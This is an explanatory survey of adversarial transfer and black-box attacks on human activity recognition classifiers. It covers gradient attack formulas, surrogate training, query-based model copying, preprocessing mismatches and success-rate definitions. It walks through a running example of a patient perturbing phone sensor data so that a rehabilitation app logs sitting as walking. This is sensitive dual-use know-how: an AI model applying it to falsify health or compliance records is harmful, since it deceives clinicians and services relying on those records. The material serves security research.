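# Black-box and transfer attacks on activity recognition models

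## Activity recognition, adversarial examples and what an attacker knows

Human activity recognition (HAR) classifies what a person is doing, such as walking, sitting or climbing stairs. Phones and watches do it with motion sensors. Other systems use video, skeleton data, radar, or the way a moving body disturbs a Wi-Fi signal. Most HAR systems rely on machine learning, and an attacker can often make a machine-learning classifier return the wrong label by slightly altering its input. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

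Adversarial examples are easiest to compute in a white-box attack, where the attacker has the target model's weights, the internal numbers set by training. A black-box attack uses neither the target's weights nor its gradients. In a transfer attack, which is one kind of black-box attack, the attacker computes a change to the input on a surrogate model and then tries it on the target. In a query attack, the other kind, the attacker refines the change by repeatedly reading the target's outputs. Real attackers seldom have the weights, so it matters whether white-box results make activity recognition look safer or more fragile than it is. The answer depends a good deal on the model's input, how much of it the attacker may change, and what researchers count as a success.

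### From a moving phone to a label

*Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2012) contains recordings from 30 volunteers who wore a phone at the waist while they walked, went up and down stairs, sat, stood and lay down. The phone's accelerometer took 50 readings a second, each with three numbers, one per axis. The researchers filtered out noise and cut the stream into windows of 128 readings, or 2.56 seconds, so one accelerometer window is a block of 384 numbers. Neighbouring windows overlap by half, so nearly every reading falls in two windows, and anyone who changes that reading in the original signal changes both.

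An accelerometer measures gravity as well as the body's motion. To separate them, the researchers use a low-pass filter with a cutoff of 0.3 Hz, treating the slow part of the signal as gravity and the faster part as body motion.

The next step is scaling, which sets the units in which most papers state the size of an attack. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) maps the smallest value in the data to −1 and the largest to 1. If an axis runs from −2 g to +2 g in the training data, a scaled change of 0.1 is a real change of 0.2 g, a fifth of the pull of gravity.

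The window can then be classified in two ways. The older method reduces it to hand-made features, which are summary numbers chosen by people. The UCI dataset supplies 561 of them per window, drawn from the time and frequency domains. Reyes-Ortiz, Anguita and colleagues give their range as −1 to 1 in the readme, *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones Dataset*. Sah and Ghasemzadeh compute 45 statistical features and feed them to six kinds of classifier, including a support vector classifier, a random forest and a small neural network. The other method passes the raw window to a convolutional neural network, whose early layers learn to extract features during training. A neural network outputs one raw score per activity, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the activity with the highest probability becomes the label.

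Wi-Fi recognition works the same way, except that the window holds channel state information (CSI), a receiver's estimate of how the surroundings altered a known signal.

### Who wants a wrong label

Sah and Ghasemzadeh write that the uses of wearable activity recognition include health monitoring, rehabilitation, assessing athletes and checking whether patients take their medicine. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Smartphone Dataset for Human Activity Recognition (HAR) in Ambient Assisted Living (AAL)* (2016) adds technology that supports people in their homes. Each of these uses gives someone a reason to falsify the record. For example, a patient who sat all afternoon might want the rehabilitation log to show walking.

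In much of the recent work, however, the attacker is trying to protect people's privacy. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAW, an attack that runs on the router and protects the people in the room from a device that recognises their activities over Wi-Fi without their consent. *Privacy on the Fly* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lets phone users perturb their own motion data so that apps cannot infer gender or age from it, while aiming to keep activity recognition working. *DYSAN* (2020) pursues a similar goal by training networks against each other to sanitise the data. It also describes the usual arrangement, in which the phone sends its readings to a cloud application that recognises the activity.

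Under that arrangement, the phone's owner controls the input completely but may have no idea what model runs on the server.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

Write $x$ for the clean input, $y$ for its true label, $f$ for the classifier and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label:

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

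A targeted attack seeks a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the model output a chosen label $t$, so that $f(x+\delta) = t$, under the same limit. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. The definition also assumes that the true label stays the same, so a "walking" window altered enough to become a recording of sitting would not count as an adversarial example.

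The subscript $p$ names the norm, which is the rule for measuring size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms that nearly everyone uses. $L_0$ counts how many numbers changed, $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number. If an attacker shifts all 384 numbers of a window by 0.1 each, the $L_0$ size is 384, the $L_\infty$ size is 0.1, and the $L_2$ size is $0.1 \times \sqrt{384}$, or about 1.96. A budget is hard to interpret without its norm and scale.

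Studies differ widely in what they count as a small perturbation budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a sensible classifier should not react to changes so small that the sensor or file format would discard them. Song and colleagues use a similar standard. They cap the change to each sensor channel at 5% of its standard deviation or less, and never above the natural jitter they measured while ten people used phones fixed to a rigid table. Sah and Ghasemzadeh, attacking features that run from −1 to 1, allow $\epsilon = 0.5$, a quarter of the whole range. Both experiments are legitimate, but their success rates are not directly comparable because they measure different threats.

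### Four ways to compute the perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

Here $x^{*}$ is the adversarial example and $J$ is the loss, which training reduces and which is high when the model gives the true label a low probability. Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_x J$ is the rate at which the loss rises as one number in the input rises. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. With gradient entries of 0.8, −0.01 and 0.3 and a budget of 0.1, the three changes are +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, so every number changes by the full budget, however little it affects the loss on its own. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this works because hundreds of tiny changes, each in the direction that raises the loss, add up to a large change in the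 output.

One big step assumes that the loss rises in a roughly straight line. The basic iterative method of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

$$x_0^{*} = x, \qquad x_{n+1}^{*} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_n^{*} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n^{*},y))\big\}.$$

The step size is $\alpha$, $n$ counts the steps, and $\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}$ keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of its original and within the valid range of the data. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure started from a random point near $x$, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains.

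The momentum version comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients, starting from zero, and steps along that:

$$g_{n+1} = \mu\, g_n + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_n^{*},y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_n^{*},y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{n+1}^{*} = x_n^{*} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{n+1}).$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step, and setting $\mu = 0$ gives the plain iterative method. Dividing each gradient by its $L_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute values) puts the gradients of different steps on a common scale. With $N$ steps, Dong and colleagues set $\alpha = \epsilon/N$, which keeps the result inside the budget without clipping. They added momentum so that the search would not overfit to the one model that supplies the gradients. For a targeted attack, all of these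 methods replace $y$ with the chosen label $t$ and step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round. Their $L_2$ attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot h(x+\delta), \qquad h(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the logit for activity $i$. The function $h$ measures how far the highest other logit exceeds that of the target label $t$, and it stops decreasing once $t$ leads by $\kappa$, the confidence margin. The constant $c$ sets the weight given to success relative to the size of the perturbation, and a binary search finds a small value that still succeeds. To keep every value in its valid range of 0 to 1, Carlini and Wagner optimise a free variable $w$ and set $x+\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$. For data scaled from −1 to 1, $\tanh(w)$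 alone would be enough. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library, gives the untargeted form, in which $h$ compares the true label's logit with the highest other logit.

The size of the perturbation varies from input to input, so a success rate for this attack means little without the average distortion. With $\kappa = 0$, the search also stops right at the decision boundary of the wrong label, so the perturbation may easily fail on another model.

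### What "black-box" leaves open

All four formulas need $\nabla_x J$ or $Z$, and computing gradients through a network requires its weights. An attacker may have or lack at least six separate things: the weights, the architecture, the training data, the preprocessing, the right to query the model, and access to the input. There are therefore more cases than the terms white-box and black-box suggest.

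An attacker can know a model's architecture without having its weights. Someone who guesses that a Wi-Fi recogniser is a bidirectional LSTM (a common network for sequences) can train a similar surrogate without any of the original's weights. Having the weights doesn't guarantee a good attack either, since a model's gradients can be a poor guide to which input changes will fool it.

In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) systematise 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. They describe the attacker's data by its quality and quantity. Quality is whether the data overlaps with the target's training data not at all, partially or completely, and quantity is whether there is enough to train a useful model. They also group attacks by query access. An attacker may be unable to query the model, or may receive only the label, the scores of the top few labels, or every score. They note that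 a service with few classes may well return every score. This may apply to a model that recognises only six activities.

The type of feedback changes how a query attack works. According to *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), an attacker who receives scores starts from the clean input and reduces the true label's lead step by step. An attacker who receives only labels can't measure that lead, so they start from an input that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the clean one while keeping the label wrong. In HAR, that might mean starting from a sitting window and moving it towards a walking one.

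Suya and colleagues sort these conditions into a grid of 24 cells, 12 of which have no published attack. The empty cells include every case where the attacker has plenty of data that matches the target's only partly or not at all. They consider this perhaps the most realistic situation, because similar data is easy to collect and the target's data is private. Only one earlier attack was designed for cases where the attacker sees only the top few scores. When Suya and colleagues built a better one and allowed it 100,000 queries, it still mostly lost to an attack that used only labels. More information should never hurt an attacker, so the published success rates partly reflect where researchers have put their effort.

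Their grid leaves out preprocessing and access to the input, which both matter a great deal in activity recognition. Kim and colleagues compare six earlier attacks on Wi-Fi recognition. Five require the target's model, its exact input window, the duration of the activity and the sampling rate. The sixth requires all of these except the model. GRAW requires none of the four, so Kim and colleagues call it zero-knowledge. But that term covers only knowledge of the target system. GRAW still requires a surrogate trained on labelled CSI from the same activities, and control over what the router transmits.

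Sah and Ghasemzadeh also describe a black-box attacker. In their experiments on transfer between models, the surrogate and the targets are trained on the same dataset with the same 45 features, and the attacker edits the feature values directly. A real attacker would have to find a movement or signal that produces those 45 values, and nothing guarantees that one exists. Both papers correctly say that the attacker lacks the target's weights, but their attackers differ in almost every other respect.

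Limited access to the input can constrain an attacker even when the model's weights are public. Song and colleagues assume full white-box access to the model that infers gender, but the phone must perturb each reading as it arrives, before the rest of the window is known. On MotionSense, a dataset of phone recordings from 24 people, FGSM perturbations computed from past readings overturned only 23.95% of the model's correct predictions. A network trained to forecast useful perturbations raised that to 40.11%. The very tight perturbation budget presumably explains part of the difficulty, but both rates are still low for an attacker who has all the weights.

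### Counting a success

Papers use "attack success rate" for at least three different measures. Kurakin and colleagues report accuracy on a whole validation set, with clean and with attacked images, and measure the attack's effect as the drop between the two. Another method reports the share of all attacked inputs that the model misclassifies. Dong and colleagues test only on images that every model classified correctly before the attack, reasoning that fooling a model that was already wrong means little. Song and colleagues likewise divide by the number of originally correct predictions.

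Suppose an attacker sends the same 100 perturbed windows to two recognisers. Model A classified 95 of the windows correctly before they were perturbed and 55 after. Model B classified 60 correctly before and 40 after. Each model still misclassifies every window it got wrong before the attack.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 95 | 60 |
| Correct after the attack | 55 | 40 |
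| Drop in accuracy | 40 points | 20 points |
| Errors over all inputs | 45% | 60% |
| Errors over inputs first classified correctly | 42.1% | 33.3% |

B is the more vulnerable model by the second measure, but A is by the other two. The measures disagree because B makes 40 of its 60 errors even without an attack, so an attack that changed nothing would still score 40% against it. Carlini and Wagner similarly note that when a classifier is right 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs no change to the input in a fifth of cases. Zheng and colleagues define transfer differently, counting every prediction that changes, which would include a wrong label that becomes a different wrong label or even the right one.

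This matters for wearable data because clean accuracy is often modest. On the UCI data, Sah and Ghasemzadeh's support vector classifier gets 76.38% of clean test windows right. They define their success score as the number of adversarial examples that fool the target divided by the total number of samples. Under the basic iterative method, the classifier's score is 84.78%. Taken literally, the definition counts the 23.62% of windows the classifier would have got wrong anyway. Yet under the Carlini-Wagner attack its score is only 7.57%, far below its error rate with no attack. The score probably leaves out many of the windows that were wrong to begin with, since their definition of an untargeted adversarial example requires a correct label on the clean input. The other explanation, that the perturbations corrected most of the classifier's mistakes, is hard to believe. But the formula and the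 figures do not quite agree, and the choice of denominator could move some of the results by 20 points or more.

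## How a transfer attack is built

In a transfer attack, the attacker obtains data, trains a surrogate model on it, computes a perturbation against the surrogate, and adds that perturbation to the target's input. Often only the last step involves the target, so the attacker may not notice a wrong guess in the first three until the attack fails.

A patient who tries to make a rehabilitation app log an afternoon of sitting as walking is attempting a targeted attack on an unknown model that runs on a server.

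### Obtaining the data

To train a surrogate, the patient needs recordings labelled with the activities the app recognises, which the app probably lists. The recordings should also come from the same kind of sensor in roughly the same place on the body, since an accelerometer on the wrist picks up quite different motion from one at the waist.

Public datasets are the easiest source of training data for a surrogate. Burzer, King and colleagues (2026) gathered 81 candidate datasets for *HARENA*, a benchmark of motion-sensor recognition, and kept 29. They also published code for preparing the data and implementing 16 neural architectures, so an attacker could train a reasonably good surrogate without recording any data.

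Public datasets can have problems, though. PAMAP2, a popular dataset with sensors on the hand, chest and ankle, marks dropped wireless packets with the text "NaN" (not a number). According to *HeteroWear* (2026), which combines eight datasets, these entries silently corrupt every later statistic for the window unless someone filters them out. Burzer and colleagues point out that one of the 22 recordings in HARTH, supposedly a 50 Hz dataset, runs at 100 Hz. If that recording is treated as 50 Hz, the surrogate trains on movement at half its real speed.

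The patient could instead record their own movements, with the phone in its usual pocket. The sensor and its position would then match the real input, which is not guaranteed with a public dataset. But one person's movements are a narrow sample. Burzer and colleagues report that performance falls by a median of 15 points on people absent from the training data. This matters less to a patient who only wants to falsify their own log, although the target model learned from other people and may have different decision boundaries. An attacker who wants to disrupt the recognition of strangers' activities needs more volunteers. For one of their three Wi-Fi datasets, Kim and colleagues recorded 1,440 activity samples from six people over three days.

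### Training the surrogate

Next the attacker has to guess the target model's architecture, and accuracy tables are little help. In the benchmark by Burzer and colleagues, the oldest deep network leads overall, and eight architectures lie within 2.5 points of its mean score. A company could reasonably have picked any of them. The device's hardware may be a better clue, because resource requirements differ by orders of magnitude. On a microcontroller, a random forest is the fastest option and needs the least working memory, so a cheap fitness band may well use one.

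Kim and colleagues chose a bidirectional LSTM as their surrogate because it is common in Wi-Fi recognition. Before using it in an attack, they checked that it recognised activities well, and its accuracy averaged 93% across their three datasets. They consider high accuracy essential because they take it as a sign that the surrogate has learned the features that matter for the task.

An attacker who makes the same check should test the surrogate on people who are not in its training data. Earlier studies often split windows at random, which puts data from the same person in both the training and test sets. If the windows overlap, the two sets can even share some of the same readings. Burzer and colleagues cite a finding that avoiding this overlap between training and test data lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on average. An attacker who ignores it will overestimate the surrogate's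 accuracy.

### Letting the target label the data

An attacker who can query the target can use its answers as training labels for the surrogate, which then learns the target's behaviour, including its mistakes. Papernot and others developed a method of this kind against deep networks. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) extended that method, although the earlier work was not formally published until 2017.

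The attacker starts with a small set of inputs $S_0$, collects the target's labels for them, and trains a first surrogate $f'$. It will be a poor one, because the set is so small. The attacker then creates new inputs near the old ones, collects labels for those too, and trains again:

$$S_{\rho+1} = \big\{x + \lambda_\rho \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x f'_{O(x)}(x)\big) : x \in S_\rho\big\} \cup S_\rho.$$

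Here $\rho$ counts the rounds, $\lambda_\rho$ is the step size, $O(x)$ is the label that the target returned for $x$, and $f'_{O(x)}(x)$ is the surrogate's output for that label. The formula resembles FGSM but uses the gradient step to choose training data. This concentrates the queries in directions to which the surrogate is sensitive, whereas random noise would waste many of them.

Every round doubles the set, so 100 inputs become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Papernot and colleagues added two refinements, flipping the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds and reservoir sampling. Reservoir sampling doubles the set for the first three rounds, then adds only 400 new inputs per round. Over ten rounds, this cuts the number of queries from 102,400 to 3,600.

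On handwritten digits, a surrogate neural network trained with the original method agreed with a target neural network on 78.01% of test images. Flipping the sign raised agreement to 89.28%, and adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 82.90%. Decision trees were harder to copy, with agreement of 62.75% at best.

Tests on Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services made the attack famous. Papernot and colleagues uploaded a standard set of digit images and let each service train a model by its own method. They then trained surrogate models by querying the services, starting from 100 images, and used FGSM to perturb 10,000 test images. The table shows the share of these images that each service misclassified.

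| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

These results are dated. The budget was large, at 0.3 on pixels that run from 0 to 1. Both services also misclassified about 8% of clean digits, and the reported rates include those errors because they count all 10,000 images. Amazon's documentation described its model as logistic regression, so the logistic surrogate had the same form as its target. Still, the experiment showed that an attacker could succeed with a hundred images and a few hundred labels.

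For the rehabilitation app, 800 queries means 800 windows. A server that accepts uploaded recordings would label them quickly. A server that labels only a live stream, in non-overlapping 2.56-second windows, would need about 34 minutes for 800 windows and four and a half hours for 6,400. An app that shows only a daily total would give the patient no usable labels. Sah and Ghasemzadeh describe an attacker who can either train on public data or learn from the target's answers, but the threat model for their four kinds of transfer uses a surrogate trained on a source dataset.

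Distillation gets more out of each query when the target returns probabilities. The attacker trains a smaller network to reproduce the whole output, for example by minimising

$$\sum_{x \in S} \sum_i f(x)_i \,\log \frac{f(x)_i}{f'(x)_i},$$

where $i$ runs over the activities. The sum is zero when the two networks agree exactly. If the target gives a window 0.60 for walking and 0.35 for climbing stairs, the surrogate learns that the window lies close to the boundary with stairs, which the label "walking" alone would hide. Researchers have attacked general time-series classifiers through distilled networks. Amazon's service offered confidence values too, but Papernot and colleagues used only the labels, to keep the threat realistic.

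### Starting from a public pretrained model

Some attackers may be able to skip most of this training. Research groups now release pretrained encoders, which are networks that have learned from many datasets to turn a raw signal into useful features. Other developers add a classifier to one of these encoders and adapt the result to their own task. An attacker who downloads the same encoder may already have a large part of the private target model.

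The closest measured case concerns EEG, the recording of brain signals from the scalp. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, attacked private classifiers built on four public encoders. Their attacker has the encoder's weights and 20 labelled examples per class, and never queries the target. An encoder outputs features and no class scores, so they construct the scores. They average the features of each class's examples into a prototype $p_c$ and compare a new input with every prototype:

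$$s_c(x) = \cos\big(z(x),\,p_c\big), \qquad J(x,y) = -\log\frac{e^{s_y(x)}}{\sum_c e^{s_c(x)}}.$$

The vector $z(x)$ holds the features of $x$, rescaled so that directions with a lot of variation within each class don't dominate the comparison. A single FGSM step on this loss gives the perturbation, with a budget of 0.1 on signals with a standard deviation of one.

With the three general-purpose encoders, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) fell by 22.90 points on average. The drop was 31.78 points when the target's owner froze the encoder and trained only a new final layer, and 14.02 when the owner retrained the whole network. One fully retrained seizure detector fell only from 81.80% to 77.37%. Cong and colleagues also tried reference examples from a single person in a different dataset, recorded with different equipment. With these examples, movement-imagination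 classifiers still lost 16.70 points on average.

Work on images supports the same conclusion. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) gives evidence that a pretrained image model's strengths and weaknesses under attack largely persist when its owner trains only a new final layer. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) and *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) both concern attackers who download a public encoder and use it to attack models built on it, even after those models have been fine-tuned.

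Nobody appears to have measured this for motion sensors, but suitable encoders are being developed. In *HALO*, Ding, Zhang and Ouyang (2026) trained a model with about 35 million parameters on ten public datasets, and they promise to release it upon publication. *EdgeHAR* (2026) presents another such model, which adapts to a new dataset using 2% of that dataset's samples. Its "transfer" results measure recognition accuracy on new datasets, people and body positions, not whether a perturbation would carry over.

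The EEG result is worrying only if companies build their recognisers on public encoders. Burzer and colleagues argue that the tight memory and energy limits of wearables favour compact models trained for one arrangement of sensors. Such a model shares no weights with *HALO*, so *HALO* would be an ordinary surrogate, though it might still be convenient because it accepts any sampling rate and number of channels.

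### Computing a perturbation that transfers

The patient now has a surrogate and can run any of the gradient attacks against it. The danger is that the perturbation exploits quirks of that one network. Zheng and colleagues sort the remedies by the part of the attack that they change, and several of them fit into one pair of formulas:

$$G_n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \nabla_x J_m\big(T_m(x_n^{*}),\,y\big), \qquad g_{n+1} = \mu\, g_n + \frac{G_n}{\|G_n\|_1}.$$

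Here $J_m$ is the loss of surrogate $m$, and $T_m$ is a transformation of the input. The attacker then steps along $\mathrm{sign}(g_{n+1})$ as before. With one surrogate, no transformation and $\mu = 0$, the attack reduces to the basic iterative method.

The attack uses momentum when $\mu$ is above zero. Gradient entries that keep changing sign from step to step then cancel out, while entries that keep the same sign add up. Sah and Ghasemzadeh compared attacks with and without momentum on wearable data. They attacked a small neural network on the UCI features and tested the resulting adversarial examples on five other classifiers. When the target label was "sitting", momentum raised success against the support vector classifier from 35.00% to 59.37%, and against logistic regression from 40.02% to 69.14%. Against the decision tree, success fell from 25.01% to 21.41%. For untargeted attacks,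 momentum changed the scores by less than 1.3 points.

The attack uses several surrogates when $M$ is greater than one. A perturbation that fools three different networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. The formula averages the surrogates' gradients, but Dong and colleagues average the logits and then compute a single loss.

The attack applies random transformations through $T_m$. One method from 2019 randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient, which favours perturbations that still work after small changes to the input. SIA, a later method, applies many different transformations to a single image. Zheng and colleagues tested 98 pairs of techniques on image classifiers, and SIA with an averaged-logit ensemble did best, with a 78.5% success rate across targets.

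Resizing makes little sense for accelerometer data. The equivalent might be to shift the window by a few readings, resample it slightly or rotate its axes. Each change would also make the perturbation less dependent on a detail of the target that the attacker doesn't know. These suggestions are inferred from how the method works, and Sah and Ghasemzadeh's experiments on model-to-model transfer don't test them.

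Other techniques change the surrogate instead of the update rule. The attacker can fine-tune the surrogate and then sample many sets of weights close to the fine-tuned ones, so that each $J_m$ belongs to a variant of the same network. Averaging over the variants smooths the loss and reduces the influence of directions that suit only one exact set of weights. Zheng and colleagues found this family the most promising, even for targeted attacks, but it needs extra training. Bayesian surrogates for skeleton recognition use a similar idea.

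Adversarial training offers yet another kind of surrogate. It is normally a defence, in which the developer trains the model on perturbed inputs:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner part searches for the perturbation that most increases the model's loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to withstand it. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested whether models trained this way make good surrogates. They trained 36 image networks with a small perturbation budget of 2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and took ordinary versions of the same networks from a public collection.

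The main comparison used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. The attack perturbed 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16. It combined momentum with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over 20 copies of the image at increasing brightness. The table shows the targets' accuracy under attack, averaged over 32 pairs per cell, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

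| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Switching to an adversarially trained surrogate lowered the accuracy of the robust targets by a further 34.93 points, but that of the ordinary ones by only 6.30. If the rehabilitation app uses an ordinary model, as seems likely, the second figure is the better guide to what the patient would gain. The two columns are hard to compare because the adversarially trained networks classify only 50% to 72% of clean images correctly, and the averages don't correct for that. Awad and colleagues also found that, with ordinary training, attacks transferred well between close relatives, such as a small and a large DenseNet. These results are all for photographs, and the size of the effect on motion data is unknown.

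### Applying it to the target

Finally, the patient adds the perturbation to the phone's readings. At this step, the surrogate's input format must match the target's, or the perturbation reaches the target distorted.

The target's window length is hard to guess. Burzer and colleagues found that different studies cut the same dataset, PAMAP2, into windows of 1.28, 4 and 5.12 seconds. If the surrogate uses 2.56-second windows and the target uses 5.12-second windows, each target window contains two consecutive perturbations that the attacker computed separately. Even if both use 2.56 seconds, the target's windows may start 1.28 seconds later than the surrogate's, so that each contains the second half of one perturbation and the first half of the next.

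Kim and colleagues saw a related problem in Wi-Fi. Attacks that use the whole recording put most of their power into a few critical moments, so a target model that relies on other moments receives very little of it. Their system, GRAW, spreads the power more evenly by using only the five most recent channel estimates.

A difference in sampling rate between the surrogate and the target can weaken or remove a perturbation. The datasets that Ding and colleagues examined have sampling rates from 20 to 100 Hz, so four seconds of movement can contain 80 to 400 readings. If the surrogate works at 50 Hz, a perturbation that changes sign at every reading oscillates at 25 Hz. A target that works at 20 Hz can't represent frequencies above 10 Hz, so the oscillation disappears if the target filters the signal properly before downsampling.

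Slower perturbations may transfer between models that use different sampling rates. GRAW's surrogate used a Wi-Fi dataset at 50 Hz and one target used the same dataset at 500 Hz, but the attack still reduced that target's average accuracy to chance. However, the perturbation was large, with at least half the amplitude of the signal.

Published descriptions don't always make the sampling rate clear either. Kim and colleagues list another public Wi-Fi dataset at 320 Hz, but they list the two classifiers they test on it at 1,000 Hz.

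Scaling errors change the size of the attack. If the surrogate's scale runs from −2 g to +2 g, a budget of 0.1 is 0.2 g. On a target whose scale runs from −8 g to +8 g, the same 0.2 g is only 0.025, a quarter of what the attacker planned. Awad and colleagues found a much larger mismatch between image networks. Some take pixel values from 0 to 255 and others take values from −1 to 1, so a budget of 1 on the smaller scale is about 128 on the larger. They had to build the same preprocessing into every model before they could compare the models.

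Some preprocessing removes part of the perturbation. *HALO* splits the signal into patches, typically about a second long, then subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Adding the same amount to every reading in a patch therefore has no effect.

Mistakes about the sensor axes can make an attack backfire. If the target's vertical axis points down and the surrogate's points up, an unconverted change of +0.1 moves the signal opposite to the intended direction. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss the attacker wanted to raise. Swapping two axes applies a perturbation meant for vertical motion to a sideways channel. The patient can look up the phone's axis convention, but the server may rotate the readings before classifying them.

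Experimenters tend to remove these errors beforehand, so it is hard to say how much each one reduces an attack's success in wearable recognition. Sah and Ghasemzadeh chose three datasets with the same sampling rate and gave them all the same window length and scale. *TASAR* (2024), a study of transfer between skeleton classifiers, likewise converts its data to one format because the classifiers preprocess it differently. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the model, but the resulting success rates are for an attacker who has already guessed the target's input format correctly.

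## Why a perturbation made for one model fools another

Even if the attacker has guessed the target's input format correctly, the perturbation was made for a different model, so whether it works depends on how similarly the two models respond to the same changes in the input. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results.

### The linear case

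Suppose the rehabilitation app's model takes only four numbers as input and distinguishes only two activities. It computes a score, $\sum_i w_{t,i}\,x_i + b$, and outputs "walking" if the score is above zero and "sitting" if it is below. Here $x_i$ are the inputs, $w_{t,i}$ are the weights of the target model $t$, and $b$ is a constant. The patient wants to raise the score of a sitting input. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $\sum_i w_{t,i}\,\delta_i$, whatever the original input.

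The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, so a sign attack needs only the sign of each weight. The patient doesn't know the target's weights $w_t$, so they use the surrogate's weights $w_s$ and set $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{s,i})$. The first expression below is the resulting rise in the target's score. The second is the rise the patient would get by using the target's weights, since a number times its sign is its absolute value.

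$$\text{transfer: } \epsilon \sum_i w_{t,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{s,i}) \qquad\qquad \text{white-box: } \epsilon \sum_i |w_{t,i}|$$

Both sums contain the same numbers, but the transfer attack's sum subtracts those for weights whose signs differ between the two models. The table shows the calculation for a budget of 0.1.

| Input | Target weight | Surrogate weight | Change from surrogate | Effect on target's score | Effect of white-box attack |
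|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Total | | | | +0.10 | +0.26 |

If the sitting input lies 0.2 below the boundary, the white-box attack crosses it, but the transferred attack gets only halfway. The transferred attack needs a budget of 0.2 to reach the boundary, while the white-box attack needs about 0.077.

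The surrogate has three of the four signs right, but it is wrong on the third input, which has a large weight in the target model. If the mistake had been on the fourth input instead, the transferred shift would have been 0.20. The sign method makes the mistake worse because it changes the third input by the full budget, even though the surrogate gives that input little weight. With an $L_2$ budget, the patient would change each input in proportion to its surrogate weight, and the transferred attack would keep 67% of the white-box effect instead of 38%.

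A surrogate that had learned nothing relevant would get about half the weight wrong, and on average its perturbation would do nothing.

### Deep networks

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extend this argument to any model with a gradient by treating the loss as a straight line close to the input. For an $L_2$ budget, the transferred perturbation raises the target's loss $J_t$ by roughly

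$$\Delta J_t \approx \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x J_t\|_2\, R, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla_x J_s \cdot \nabla_x J_t}{\|\nabla_x J_s\|_2\,\|\nabla_x J_t\|_2}.$$

The length of the target's gradient, $\|\nabla_x J_t\|_2$, is the target's sensitivity, which measures how much its loss can rise for a given change in the input. $R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. $R$ is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, as in a white-box attack, and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the four-number example, it is 0.67.

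A third proposed factor is the variability of the surrogate's loss, meaning how much its loss at the attacked input would change if the surrogate were retrained on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. If the loss would change a lot, the attack has probably found a peak that exists only in that one trained copy of the model, and the target is unlikely to have the same peak.

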